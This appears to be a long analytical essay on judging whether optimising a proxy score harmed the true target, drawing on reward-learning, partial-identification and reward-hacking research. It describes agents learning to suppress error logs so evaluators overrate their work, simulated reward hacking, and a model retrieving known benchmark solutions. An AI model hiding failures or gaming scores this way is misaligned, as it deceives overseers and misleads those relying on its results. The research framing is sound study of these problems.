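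Judging whether optimisation did harm can require knowing more about θ than choosing a target does. Suppose the owners always choose a program with 100 points on both features when one is available. That choice is best for any positive θ, so a developer who wants an agent to aim for such programs need not know θ. But the developer cannot tell from that choice whether the owners lost by moving from (10, 10) to (16, 1), because the change in value, 6 − 9θ, could still be positive or negative.

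Ambiguity can also start to matter when the environment changes. Suppose a type of quick patch works half the time, and programmers' willingness to use it shows that its expected value is 5. A working patch could be worth 10 and a broken one 0, or the reverse. If an optimised agent's patches work 90% of the time, their expected value is 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when the reward can depend on an action's result, a reward function that fits the demonstrations can imply any expected reward for actions whose chances of success have changed.

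They suggest combining data from several environments. In the example, a project where such patches work 80% of the time would distinguish the two accounts, because they imply expected values of 8 and 2 there. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies this approach to agents that respond to each other's actions, and also does not try to learn the complete reward.

All these results assume that the analyst knows how people's choices depend on their values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any model of this dependence will be somewhat wrong, except possibly in very narrow domains. Learning the model from the same choices creates another identification problem. In the Boltzmann formula, reversing the signs of β and of every return leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an owner who likes tidy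 code and usually chooses well produces the same data as one who dislikes it and usually chooses badly. The analyst can reasonably rule out the second owner by assumption, but subtler errors, such as being swayed by confident comments, are much harder to rule out. Skalse and Abate also cite impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

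### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Evaluators often see a log or a summary of what an agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, extend the Boltzmann model to this case. Let s be what actually happened and o what the evaluator saw. The evaluator's belief B(s | o) is the probability that they give to s after seeing o, and they value what they saw at the average return under this belief:

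value of o = Σ B(s | o) · G(s),

where the sum runs over everything that could have happened.

Now change the return of each s by some amount D(s). The value of o changes by Σ B(s | o) · D(s). Choices depend only on differences in value, so every choice probability stays the same exactly when this sum is the same number for all observations. Since beliefs add up to 1, we can subtract that number from D and absorb it into the constant that comparisons never reveal. The condition is then

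Σ B(s | o) · D(s) = 0 for every o.

Comparisons therefore cannot reveal a change D in values if D averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees. Lang and colleagues also require D to be the total of some step-by-step reward, and they call the set of changes that meet both requirements the ambiguity.

For a small invented example, suppose an agent repairs a program and the evaluator sees only its log. A success and a hidden failure both leave a clean log, and the evaluator thinks a clean log means success with probability 0.8. An agent that does nothing leaves an empty log, which is worth 0. Three accounts of the evaluator's values then fit the same choices:

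| Account | Success | Hidden failure | Clean log, to the evaluator | Harm from turning a success into a hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden failure is bad | 10 | −10 | 6 | 20 |
| Hidden failure makes no difference | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Hidden failure is good | 5 | 10 | 6 | −5 |

In each account the evaluator prefers a clean log to an empty one by 6 points, so we could not tell the accounts apart by collecting more comparisons of logs. Changes to the values are undetectable when 0.8·D(success) + 0.2·D(failure) = 0, so we can raise the value of a hidden failure by 4 whenever we lower the value of a success by 1. The third account is absurd, and the evaluator would reject it at once if asked about hidden failures, but the evaluator is only asked to compare logs.

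### What happens if the analyst models the partial view

Standard RLHF ignores the evaluator's uncertainty. In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics processors. The agent can suppress error messages. If it does, a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as installing only the drivers. With a penalty of 1 for hiding errors, installing both is worth 11, installing only the drivers is worth 1, a visible failure is worth −4 and a hidden failure is worth −5.

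If installing CUDA is worth attempting, standard RLHF trains the agent to hide its failures unless the evaluator thinks a short log has at least a 5 in 6 chance of concealing one. A visible failure always gets a poor rating, so even a suspicious evaluator can reward concealment. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent looks better by making the evaluator overestimate its work. The opposite fault is overjustification, where the agent gives up value to keep the evaluator from underestimating its work, for example by filling the log with unwanted detail.

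They prove that when each event always produces the same observation, and no policy is both truly best and best-looking, a best-looking policy must have at least one of these faults compared with the best policy. Because the comparison is with the best policy, the theorem shows that a best-looking policy falls short of the best, but not that it is worse than doing nothing. For example, if CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent that hides failures is worth 3 on average, which is 0.5 less than the best policy but 3 more than doing nothing.

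Lang and colleagues then consider a learning algorithm that knows the evaluator's beliefs. Ambiguity remains in the CUDA example, because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The evaluator's comparisons determine only an average of the values of success with and without suppression. A reward function that puts an enormous value on success with suppressed messages fits them, but would teach the agent to suppress messages.

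In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a numerical library. Installing NumPy quietly leaves the same log as skipping it, yet modelling the evaluator's beliefs identifies the return. The value of skipping NumPy follows from runs that the evaluator can recognise:

(failed NumPy after Python) − (failed NumPy without Python) + (doing nothing).

If these are worth 0, −1 and 0, skipping NumPy after installing Python is worth 1. Suppose an evaluator thinks success and skipping are equally likely and values the shared log at 3.5. The evaluator must then value success at 6, since 3.5 is the average of 1 and 6. The calculation assumes that the value of a run is the sum of the values of its steps, which is false for someone who minds a failed NumPy installation more when Python is working.

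Lang and colleagues tested four settings of these examples with a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and modelling the evaluator's partial view found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicts that ambiguity remained in that setting. That leaves only the two NumPy settings as support for the claim that modelling the evaluator's view solves the problem. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than doing what looks best.

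Noise in what the evaluator sees can remove ambiguity. Return to the invented repair agent, and suppose that both outcomes sometimes leave a warning in the log, which raises the evaluator's probability of failure from 0.2 to 0.5. If the evaluator values a clean log at 6 and a log with a warning at 0, then

0.8·G(success) + 0.2·G(failure) = 6,
0.5·G(success) + 0.5·G(failure) = 0.

The only solution is 10 for success and −10 for failure. The analyst must know the evaluator's beliefs to find it, but a small error in those beliefs need not change the answer much. If the analyst sets the probability of failure after the warning at 0.49 instead of 0.5, the estimated gap between success and failure rises from 20 to 20.7. Lang and colleagues prove that, when no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. However, the tolerable error shrinks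 when different logs produce similar beliefs. If the warning raises the probability of failure only to 0.25 and the analyst uses 0.24, the estimated gap is 25 instead of 20.

### Learning from people who are wrong about the facts

Nobody forms probabilities over every possible history of a software project. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features. They describe an evaluator who sees a video of a simulated robot hand in front of a ball, believes the hand has grasped the ball, and gives a good rating. An analyst who knows about this belief can conclude that the evaluator values grasping, not necessarily a hand held in front of a ball.

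The same correction can change whether an analyst finds harm. Suppose the owners believe that the optimised program has a maintainability of 8, when it is really 1, and they choose it as often as the original. An analyst who assumes that they see the code correctly solves 6 = 9θ, gets θ = 2/3, and reports no harm. If the analyst knows what the owners believe, the equation is instead 6 = 2θ, so θ = 3 and the harm is 9 × 3 − 6 = 21 points.

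Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that evaluators believe they are seeing. Those beliefs may be false, but they must include the features that matter. If the owners never think about maintainability, their judgements can't reveal its value. Lang and Forré also show that an analyst can replace the exact model of beliefs with a more flexible one that covers it, provided no ambiguity remains in the flexible model. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but this proposal is preliminary and they haven't tested it experimentally.

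### Choosing among all the rewards that fit

When several reward functions still fit the data, most algorithms in effect pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping all of them and choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error. When the answer is a single number that could lie anywhere from m to M, the robust choice is the midpoint, (m + M)/2, and its error is at most (M − m)/2.

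In their example, a simulated person prefers one policy to another by a true difference in return of 0.39. Six pieces of feedback left a range of possible values from −0.62 to 1.02, so the robust estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary choice from that range could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

The robust answer is positive, but the range includes negative values, so the feedback did not establish which policy the person preferred. Reporting only the 0.2 would hide this. Lazzati and Metelli therefore also report the worst-case error, which measures how uninformative the feedback is for this question. The method also gives an extreme but implausible reward function as much influence as a likely one, and its guarantee holds only if the true reward is among those that fit the feedback.

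For some questions, no useful guarantee exists. In the repair example, the harm from turning a success into a hidden failure could be any number if values have no limits. If all values lie between −10 and 10, the harm lies between −5 and 20, and the robust estimate of 7.5 could be wrong by as much as 12.5. Lazzati and Metelli say that in such cases one must collect more feedback or accept weaker guarantees.

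*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies a related rule to RLHF. It minimises worst-case regret, the loss compared with the best available policy, over reward functions within a fixed distance of an estimated one. This protects against moderate errors in the estimate. But reward functions that assign very different values to hidden failures can fit the same human comparisons, so a small distance may exclude the true one.

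### What better access can change

Showing evaluators more of the work gives them more distinct things to judge. In the repair example, one comparison in which evaluators can see the hidden failure would rule out two of the three accounts. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few labour-intensive judgements based on a full view with many easier ones based on a partial view. They also suggest letting evaluators question the AI system about what it did, although nobody yet knows how to ensure that the answers reflect the information the system has.

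Evaluators can also give feedback after seeing a simulation of what follows from an AI system's output, instead of predicting it themselves. *RLHS* (2025) uses this method and argues theoretically that such hindsight generally reduces misalignment. The coding agent's owners, for example, could rate a program after watching a stranger try to extend it. That would help them judge next month's work, but a simulation of one month would reveal little about a payroll system's twentieth year.

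An evaluator with full access to a piece of work may still be unable to judge it. Lang and Forré give the example of an evaluator who can read every line of an attempted proof but cannot tell whether it is correct. Seeing the whole finished program also does not show what it would have been worth without optimisation, so even owners who know θ exactly would need a comparison with unoptimised projects to estimate harm.

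## What bounds on harm can assumptions give?

Owners who cannot measure the hidden feature can still limit the possible harm by assuming that the feature did not move very far. Return to the project whose score rose from 10 to 16. The target changed by 6 + θΔx₂. Call the second term the hidden contribution, and suppose that it lies between −M and M. The target then changed by between 6 − M and 6 + M:

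| Assumed limit M | Change in the target | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | A benefit of exactly 6 |
| 4 | 2 to 10 | Benefit |
| 6 | 0 to 12 | No harm, perhaps no benefit |
| 10 | −4 to 16 | Benefit or harm |
| No limit | Any number | Benefit or harm |

A larger M makes the answer more believable but less precise, and it may become too imprecise to be useful. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, illustrate this tradeoff with an American election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people sampled responded, and 54.4% of respondents preferred Donald Trump. If we assume nothing about the non-respondents, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters usually assume that non-respondents resemble respondents once the sample is weighted, which gives an estimate of exactly 54.4%. Dominitz and Manski don't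 find that assumption credible and prefer to limit how far the two groups can differ. If they differ by at most 3 points, support was between about 51.4% and 57.4%. If they differ by up to 5 points, the lower end falls to 49.5%, and the poll no longer establishes a majority.

### The breakdown value

In the coding project, benefit is certain only if M is below 6, so 6 is the breakdown value of the claim that optimisation did good. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, build a general method on this idea, which they trace to Horowitz and Manski (1995). They start from a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that would support it, whereas analysts usually start from assumptions and see what follows.

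Stronger conclusions have lower breakdown values. For example, the claim that the target rose by at least 2 requires M to be no more than 4. If M is above the breakdown value, the claim may still be true, but the evidence is inconclusive. In this example no value of M could establish harm, because the upper bound, 6 + M, is always positive. To establish harm, the owners would need a reason to believe that the hidden contribution was below −6.

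When a conclusion rests on two assumptions, the breakdown value becomes a curve, which Masten and Poirier call a breakdown frontier. Suppose the owners assume that maintainability fell by at most F points and that each point is worth at most T. Benefit is certain if F × T is below 6, so a larger F requires a smaller T.

Masten and Poirier apply their method to survey data on the wages of former child soldiers in northern Uganda. They ask what share of people benefit from a treatment. Even a perfect randomised trial does not reveal this share, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the treatment. They assume first that treatment was as good as random, and second that people would keep the same rank in the wage distribution with or without it. Sufficiently weak conclusions still held when they relaxed both assumptions somewhat. Some stronger conclusions still held when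 they relaxed the second assumption, but not necessarily when they relaxed the first.

The breakdown value depends only on the observed score gain, so it is identified even though harm is not, and standard statistical methods apply to its sampling error. If the breakdown value of 6 is an estimate with a standard error of 1, its one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is about 4.4. The owners should then defend an M below 4.4 rather than 6.

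### How to defend a choice of M

A limit on the scale is the easiest defence. If maintainability began at 10, cannot fall below zero and has a θ of 1, its hidden contribution cannot be lower than −10. Harm is still possible, but it cannot exceed 4.

Earlier audits could justify a tighter limit if they covered projects optimised in a similar way, but the limit still would not be strict. If the largest fall in 20 comparable projects was 4 points, and the next project is like the others, there is a 1 in 21 chance that its fall will be larger. Dominitz and Manski make a similar point about polls, where the value of historical evidence depends on its quality and on how stable elections have been. They suggest following up non-respondents and comparing the findings with election results.

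The owners might also limit what the agent can do, for example by letting it edit only one small module. Most of the code then stays as maintainable as it was, provided the restriction works and an awkward change in that module does not make the others harder to maintain. The owners need to check both conditions.

Other metrics can show that a proposed M is too small. In *Beyond Validity*, Huang and Neri (2026) study proxies for surprise changes in American monetary policy. Two influential proxies disagree about the direction of the surprise in about 44% of months. Huang and Neri limit how contaminated each proxy may be, without assuming that any is uncontaminated. They then use conflicts among the proxies, together with other economic restrictions, to rule out limits that are too strict. They also recommend reporting the minimum proxy quality that each conclusion needs.

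In the earlier example, one of two metrics in the target's units rose by 6 while the other fell by 2. If each of these changes is within M of the true change in the target, M must be at least 4, since otherwise no value is close enough to both. With M = 5, the true change lies between 1 and 3, whereas the first metric alone would have allowed anything from 1 to 11. The second metric rules out the large benefits, but the lower end is still 6 − M, so the claim of benefit has the same breakdown value as before.

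The owners should choose M before they see which conclusion it supports. If they choose M = 5 because the breakdown value is 6, they have assumed the benefit they wanted to establish.

### A bound from correlation

If the owners have past data on the target, they can replace M with two quantities that are easier to check. One is how well the score tracked the target before optimisation, and the other is how far optimisation has changed the agent's behaviour.

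Suppose the score and the target are each shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the old policy. Let r be their correlation, assumed positive, and let D be the gain in the average score under the new policy. For each possible outcome, let L be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. L averages 1 under the old policy, and its variance there is the chi-squared divergence, χ². If the policy does not change, χ² is 0. If the new policy picks at random from the best fifth of the old programs, L is 5 for those programs and 0 for the rest, so χ² is 4.

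To find the average of any quantity under the new policy, we can multiply it by L and average under the old policy. The next step is to split both the target and L into a part that follows the score and a part that does not:

v = rs + √(1 − r²)·u,

L = 1 + Ds + w.

Under the old policy, u and w average zero and are uncorrelated with s. The variance of u is 1 and the variance of w is χ² − D². Multiplying the two lines and averaging gives

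target gain = rD + √(1 − r²)·(average of uw).

The average of uw is a covariance, so it cannot be lower than minus the product of the two standard deviations. Therefore

target gain ≥ rD − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − D²).

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) obtain the same bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by searching for the worst target that has correlation r with the score. Changing the minus sign before the second term to a plus gives an upper bound.

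An earlier theorem by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, gives a looser lower bound:

target gain ≥ (D − √(1 − r²)·√χ²)/r.

With r = 0.8 and D = 2, the bounds are as follows, in standard deviations of the target:

| χ² | Lower bound | Upper bound | Lower bound of Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.38 |
| 13 | −0.2 | 3.4 | −0.20 |

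At χ² = 4 the whole change in behaviour follows the score, so the gain is exactly 1.6. As χ² grows with D fixed, more of the change is unrelated to the score and could have damaged the target. Both lower bounds reach zero at χ² = D²/(1 − r²), which is about 11.1 here. The two theorems therefore guarantee a benefit in the same cases, but the newer one guarantees a larger benefit when χ² is small.

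The worst case can look harmless in the old data. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the new policy picks at random from the top 1% of programs. Then D is about 2.7, χ² is 99, and with r = 0.8 the lower bound is about −3.6. A target that reaches this bound follows the score almost perfectly in the other 99% of programs and drops sharply in the top 1%, yet its overall correlation with the score is still 0.8. If the target's average rose linearly with the score, the same selection would bring a gain of about 2.1, but r alone does not justify that assumption.

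### What the bound needs

D and χ² can be estimated from data on the agent's behaviour, but r has to be estimated from data on the target. The audits need to cover only the starting policy, because the bound still holds even if the correlation breaks down after optimisation. This is an advantage over the surrogate index.

Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of outcomes with known true rewards and computing a confidence interval with Fisher's z-transformation. If the owners audit 100 outcomes and find a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. With D = 2 and χ² = 8, benefit is guaranteed only if r exceeds 0.71, and the lower end of this interval is barely above that. If they found the same correlation in only 30 audits, the interval would start at 0.62 and the lower bound on the gain would be about −0.3.

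The bound also assumes that the outcomes used to calculate χ² include everything that affects the target. Comparing only the old and new distributions of scores will usually give too small a χ², because the programs behind a given score may have changed as well. The owners could compare the full text of the programs instead, but an optimised agent may write programs that the old agent would almost never have written, which makes χ² enormous. If the new policy produces something the old one never did, χ² is infinite and the bound sets no limit. This may happen when an agent starts to memorise test answers.

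Keeping the agent's individual decisions close to what they were is also not enough. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can eventually take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that penalising changes in individual decisions, as developers commonly do when training chatbots, cannot guarantee improvement in general. An agent with a slightly stronger preference for quick patches could likewise end up with a very different program.

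### Experiments with a penalty on change

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimisation of a correlated proxy that leaves the true reward below that of the starting policy. This is harm if the starting policy would otherwise have stayed in use. They optimised a faulty score in five simulated settings, with and without a penalty based on χ². In the traffic setting, for example, the score was average speed and the target was short journeys. Without a penalty, the agent stopped a car on a slip road forever so that traffic on the motorway could flow freely. The median true rewards, where higher is better, were:

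| Setting | Starting policy | Optimised without a penalty | Optimised with a χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Unrestricted optimisation did harm in all five settings, and the penalty turned the harm into a benefit. This is good evidence that limiting the change in behaviour can help. But the table gives results for the penalty strength that did best on the true reward in each setting, and as Liu and colleagues point out, it can't be chosen that way when the true reward is unknown. In the chatbot setting, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could exploit it with enough optimisation.

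Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise their own lower bound. They chose r without using the true reward, by trying several values and selecting one based on the worst-case return. All five selected policies beat their starting policies on the true reward. However, this procedure does not estimate the actual correlation, and a poor choice of r could leave a policy worse than it started. In the tomato setting, the starting policy had a true reward of 5.96. Training with r = 0.4 raised it to 8.24, while training with r = 0.7 lowered it to 0.16.

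In the four settings where Liu and colleagues report results for the whole range of r, the lower bound on the gain was negative for every policy their method produced. The theorem therefore guaranteed none of the improvements, and only measuring the true reward could reveal them. A negative lower bound doesn't show harm either, since Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some settings a policy can improve both the score and the target even though their lower bound never rises above zero.

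### Does a prior settle the matter?

Bayesians might object that they can always give a probability of harm. They start with a prior, a probability distribution representing their beliefs before seeing the data, and update it as data arrive. This is mathematically possible even for a quantity that the data do not identify.

Suppose two analysts know that the score rose by exactly 6. Each has a normal prior for the hidden contribution with a standard deviation of 3, but the first analyst's prior has a mean of −6 and the second's −3. Optimisation did harm if the hidden contribution was below −6, so the first analyst gives harm a probability of 50% and the second 16%. More scores will not change either probability, because both analysts assume that the hidden contribution is independent of the scores.

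An analyst's prior could assume that bigger score gains usually come with bigger hidden losses. The analyst would then revise the probability of harm after learning the score gain. But the size of the revision would come from this assumption, which cannot be tested with the scores, and once the gain was known exactly, more score data would not change the probability further.

Data on the target would bring the analysts' probabilities of harm closer together. If an audit estimated the hidden contribution at −4 with a standard error of 1, those probabilities would fall to about 3% and 1%.

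Choosing a prior that seems neutral does not help, because different priors can seem neutral and give very different probabilities of harm. Suppose we know only that maintainability fell by between 0 and 4 points and that θ is between 0 and 2. The loss, which is their product, is then between 0 and 8. If we treat every loss in that range as equally likely, the probability that it exceeds 6 is 25%. If we instead treat the fall and θ as independent, with every value of each equally likely, the probability is about 3%. The scores give no reason to prefer either prior.

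Bayesian intervals have a related problem. Suppose the hidden contribution is between −8 and 8, so that the target changed by between −2 and 14. With a flat prior, the central 95% interval for the change runs from −1.6 to 13.6, however many scores we have. If the true change was −1.9, the interval will always miss it. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) confirms Moon and Schorfheide's result that, in large samples, such intervals are too small to contain the truth as often as the usual standard requires. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* explains that they lie inside the identified set.

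Bayesians can avoid this by making inferences about the identified set instead of the quantity inside it. The data identify the ends of the set, so the prior's influence on them fades as data accumulate. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) therefore recommends reporting intervals for the set alongside the usual ones. If the two analysts agreed on M, they would then agree that the target changed by between 6 − M and 6 + M.

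Dominitz and Manski object that researchers often have little credible basis for choosing a prior over what is missing. This objection is strong against reporting "a 16% probability of harm" as a finding about the project, but weaker against a prior built from audits of similar projects, because that prior contains information about the target. An analyst can also report how the probability of harm depends on the prior, for example that it rises from 16% to 50% as the prior mean moves from −3 to −6.

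### Decisions when the sign is unknown

The owners may have to act before anyone finds out whether optimisation did harm. Suppose they must choose between keeping the optimised agent for similar projects and going back to the old one, and that the change in the target will be the same as before. If M is below 6, keeping the optimised agent is better in every possible case. Otherwise, each option is better in some cases. Dominitz and Manski note that almost everyone agrees to reject an option that is never better and sometimes worse, but that no rule for choosing among the remaining options is best overall.

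Under the maximin rule, which Abraham Wald studied, the owners choose the option with the best worst case. Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic and proposed minimax regret. Under his rule, the owners choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the loss compared with the best option. Bayesians choose the option with the highest expected value under their prior.

Take M = 15, which covers nearly everything that both analysts consider possible. The target then changed by between −9 and 21. Suppose the owners could also pay 1 point per project for a perfect audit before deciding:

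| Option | Worst case | Largest regret | Expected value, prior mean −6 | Expected value, prior mean −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the optimised agent | −9 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Go back to the old agent | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the optimised agent on 70% of projects | −6.3 | 6.3 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Audit first, then choose | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.25 |

Without an audit, the owners would choose the old agent under maximin. Under minimax regret, they would choose the optimised agent if they must treat all projects alike, and the 70% split if they need not. The split limits the loss whichever agent turns out to be better, and if the owners assign projects to the agents at random, a later audit could compare the two groups. The analyst with a prior mean of −3 would keep the optimised agent, while the other analyst would be indifferent.

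The minimax-regret choice depends on the upper limit as well as the lower one. If the owners are sure that maintainability did not improve, the target changed by between −9 and 6. The maximum regret is then 9 for keeping the agent and 6 for going back, so the rule selects the old agent. A symmetric limit M is convenient, but it gives large hidden improvements as much weight as large hidden losses, and the owners may have no reason to expect such improvements.

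The value of an audit also depends on the decision rule. Under maximin, the owners would never give up any points for one, because keeping the old agent guarantees a change of zero and giving up anything for an audit makes the worst case negative. This is a serious weakness when the main problem is missing information. Under minimax regret, they would give up as much as 6.3 points per project for a perfect audit, or 9 if they could not split the projects. The analyst with a prior mean of −6 would give up at most 1.2 points, and the one with a prior mean of −3 at most 0.25, because an audit is less likely to change that analyst's decision.

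An audit that measured the change in the target with a standard error of 1 point would be worth about 1.1 points to the first analyst and 0.2 to the second, almost as much as a perfect audit. More test scores would be worth nothing to either analyst, because both already know the score gain and more scores would not change their choices.

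## Which claims about the consequences of gaming does the evidence support?

People who write about gaming seldom report a range such as 6 − M to 6 + M. They say that an agent cheated, that the cheating did damage, or that no damage followed. These claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Least evidence it needs | Can scores alone support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The target rose with the score | Measurements of the target before and after, or a limit on the hidden loss that is below the rise in the score | No |
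| Gaming occurred | Evidence of how the score rose, such as memorised answers | Sometimes, if we know what honest scores would look like |
| Gaming did harm | A comparison of the target with and without it | No |
| Gaming did no harm | The same comparison, precise enough to exclude any harm that matters | No |
| Harm was at most h | A limit on the hidden loss, no larger than h plus the rise in the score | No, but they supply the rise |
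| More optimisation will do more harm | Measurements of the target at several levels of optimisation, and a reason to expect the trend to continue | No |

Of the claims about gaming, the one that scores come closest to supporting is that it occurred, as with the spike at New York's pass mark. More often, the evidence for this comes from watching how an agent earned its score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a check by the software company Cursor. An AI model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successes had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The pass rate could not have revealed this. The retrieval does not establish harm either, because an owner who only wants a bug fixed may be happy with a copied fix. But it does mislead a buyer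 who uses the pass rate to predict how the agent will handle new bugs.

Claims of harm also need a baseline. Suppose the target would have been 110 without optimisation and 130 if the agent had optimised honestly, but the agent games the tests and the target ends at 115. The owners are 15 points worse off than with honest optimisation but 5 points better off than with no optimisation, which is the baseline for harm as defined here.

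A bound needs less evidence than an estimate because it requires only a credible limit on the hidden loss, not a measurement of the target. "No harm" is the case where h is zero.

Predictions about further optimisation need the most evidence. In Neth's example, the project that begins at (2, 4) has the same target value when the score is 2 and when it is 4. Someone who measured the target only at those two points would conclude that optimisation made no difference, and would not foresee the loss from optimising further.

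### "No harm was seen"

Suppose the owners of the coding project run a check and it finds nothing wrong. Let p be the probability that the check would find a problem if optimisation had done harm, and f the probability of a false alarm if it had not. A clean result multiplies the odds of harm by

(1 − p)/(1 − f).

Suppose the owners initially thought harm had a 50% probability, and f is 5%. If the check would catch harm 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that probability to about 10%. If it would catch harm only 10% of the time, the probability falls to 49%. If p equals f, the result does not change the probability. Rerunning the same test suite is an example, because its results do not depend on maintainability.

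A survey or experiment can also fail to find a difference because it is imprecise. Researchers can address this with an equivalence test, in which they choose a margin within which a difference would not matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed developers on 26 items about their experience of programming with and without AI. Fourteen items showed no significant difference, but only four of those passed an equivalence test, two of them barely. For the other ten, the data did not establish whether there was a difference.

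### "The harm is hidden"

The same formula limits what people who suspect harm can conclude from a clean result. If they expect a clean result whether or not optimisation did harm, getting one does not support their suspicion. The scores in the two-feature model also fit a hidden improvement of any size, so someone could claim a hidden benefit on the same grounds.

A claim of hidden harm becomes testable once someone specifies a measurement that would differ if the claim were true. For example, someone might predict that a programmer new to the code will need twice as long to add a feature to the optimised program as to an unoptimised one. If the times are equal, the prediction was wrong. They may then say that the harm will appear with a larger feature, or next year. That could be right, but it is a new claim, and each failed prediction should make us less confident in the next.

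A harm is hidden if a given set of measurements does not detect it, though other measurements may. In the CAST trial, counting irregular heartbeats did not reveal that the heart drugs were causing deaths, which became plain once the investigators compared deaths in the two groups. Similarly, a test suite does not detect that code was copied, even when this is obvious to a programmer who reads it.

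The objection has more force when a defect will never affect anyone, like tangled code in a script that the owners run once and delete. Other losses go unnoticed only because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A pupil who skipped an advanced course because of an inflated mark may never learn that they would otherwise have taken it. No record of that pupil could reveal the loss, but researchers can estimate how common such losses are by comparing large groups. The objection succeeds against a claim of harm that no measurement could reveal even in principle, because such a claim does not specify what anyone lost.

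### A firm that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set a public target for a score. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging makes it part of the product. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the target. In their strictest main analysis, He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute a rise of about 46% to AI use and the rest to company-wide trends. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly.

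Developers could have met such a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, so He and colleagues looked for signs of gaming. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting would have shrunk it. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and most of the gain followed each developer's own adoption of AI, not the announcement of the target. These results are good evidence against splitting and padding, but they do not establish that the software became more valuable. AI tools may write more lines for the same job, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not measure what the added code accomplishes.

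Whether the stable revert rate is evidence against harm depends on the kind of harm. For a fault to appear in that rate, somebody has to notice it, trace it to a particular change, and undo that change instead of patching it:

| Possible harm | Would it raise the revert rate? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A change breaks the product on release | Usually | Incident reports |
| A small bug annoys users for weeks | Seldom, because developers tend to patch such bugs | Bug reports, follow-up fixes |
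| Tangled code slows down later work | Hardly ever | The time a newcomer needs to extend it |
| A change opens a security hole | Not until someone finds the hole | A security audit |
| Developers stop understanding their own product | No | Questions about how the code works |

The last of these is a realistic worry, since respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* reported that they more often lost track of what their code should do when they used AI.

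Even for the harms it can catch, the revert rate can fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers wrote about 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests, so the share of pull requests that were reverts fell by about a fifth. The combined change is an improvement if the company cares about how often a typical change goes wrong, but it may be a deterioration if the company cares about how many failures its customers see each month.

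The revert rate also combines two unknowns, the share of changes that are faulty and the share of faults that somebody notices and undoes. A rate of 2% could mean that 4% of changes are faulty and developers revert half of those, or that 8% are faulty and they revert a quarter. He and colleagues argue that careless review would let more faults into the product and so raise the number of reverts. This is reasonable if people are as likely as before to notice a fault after merging, but that may have changed. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. People who have not read the code are probably slower to trace a fault to it.

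Review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had roughly halved since early 2024. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source changes that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

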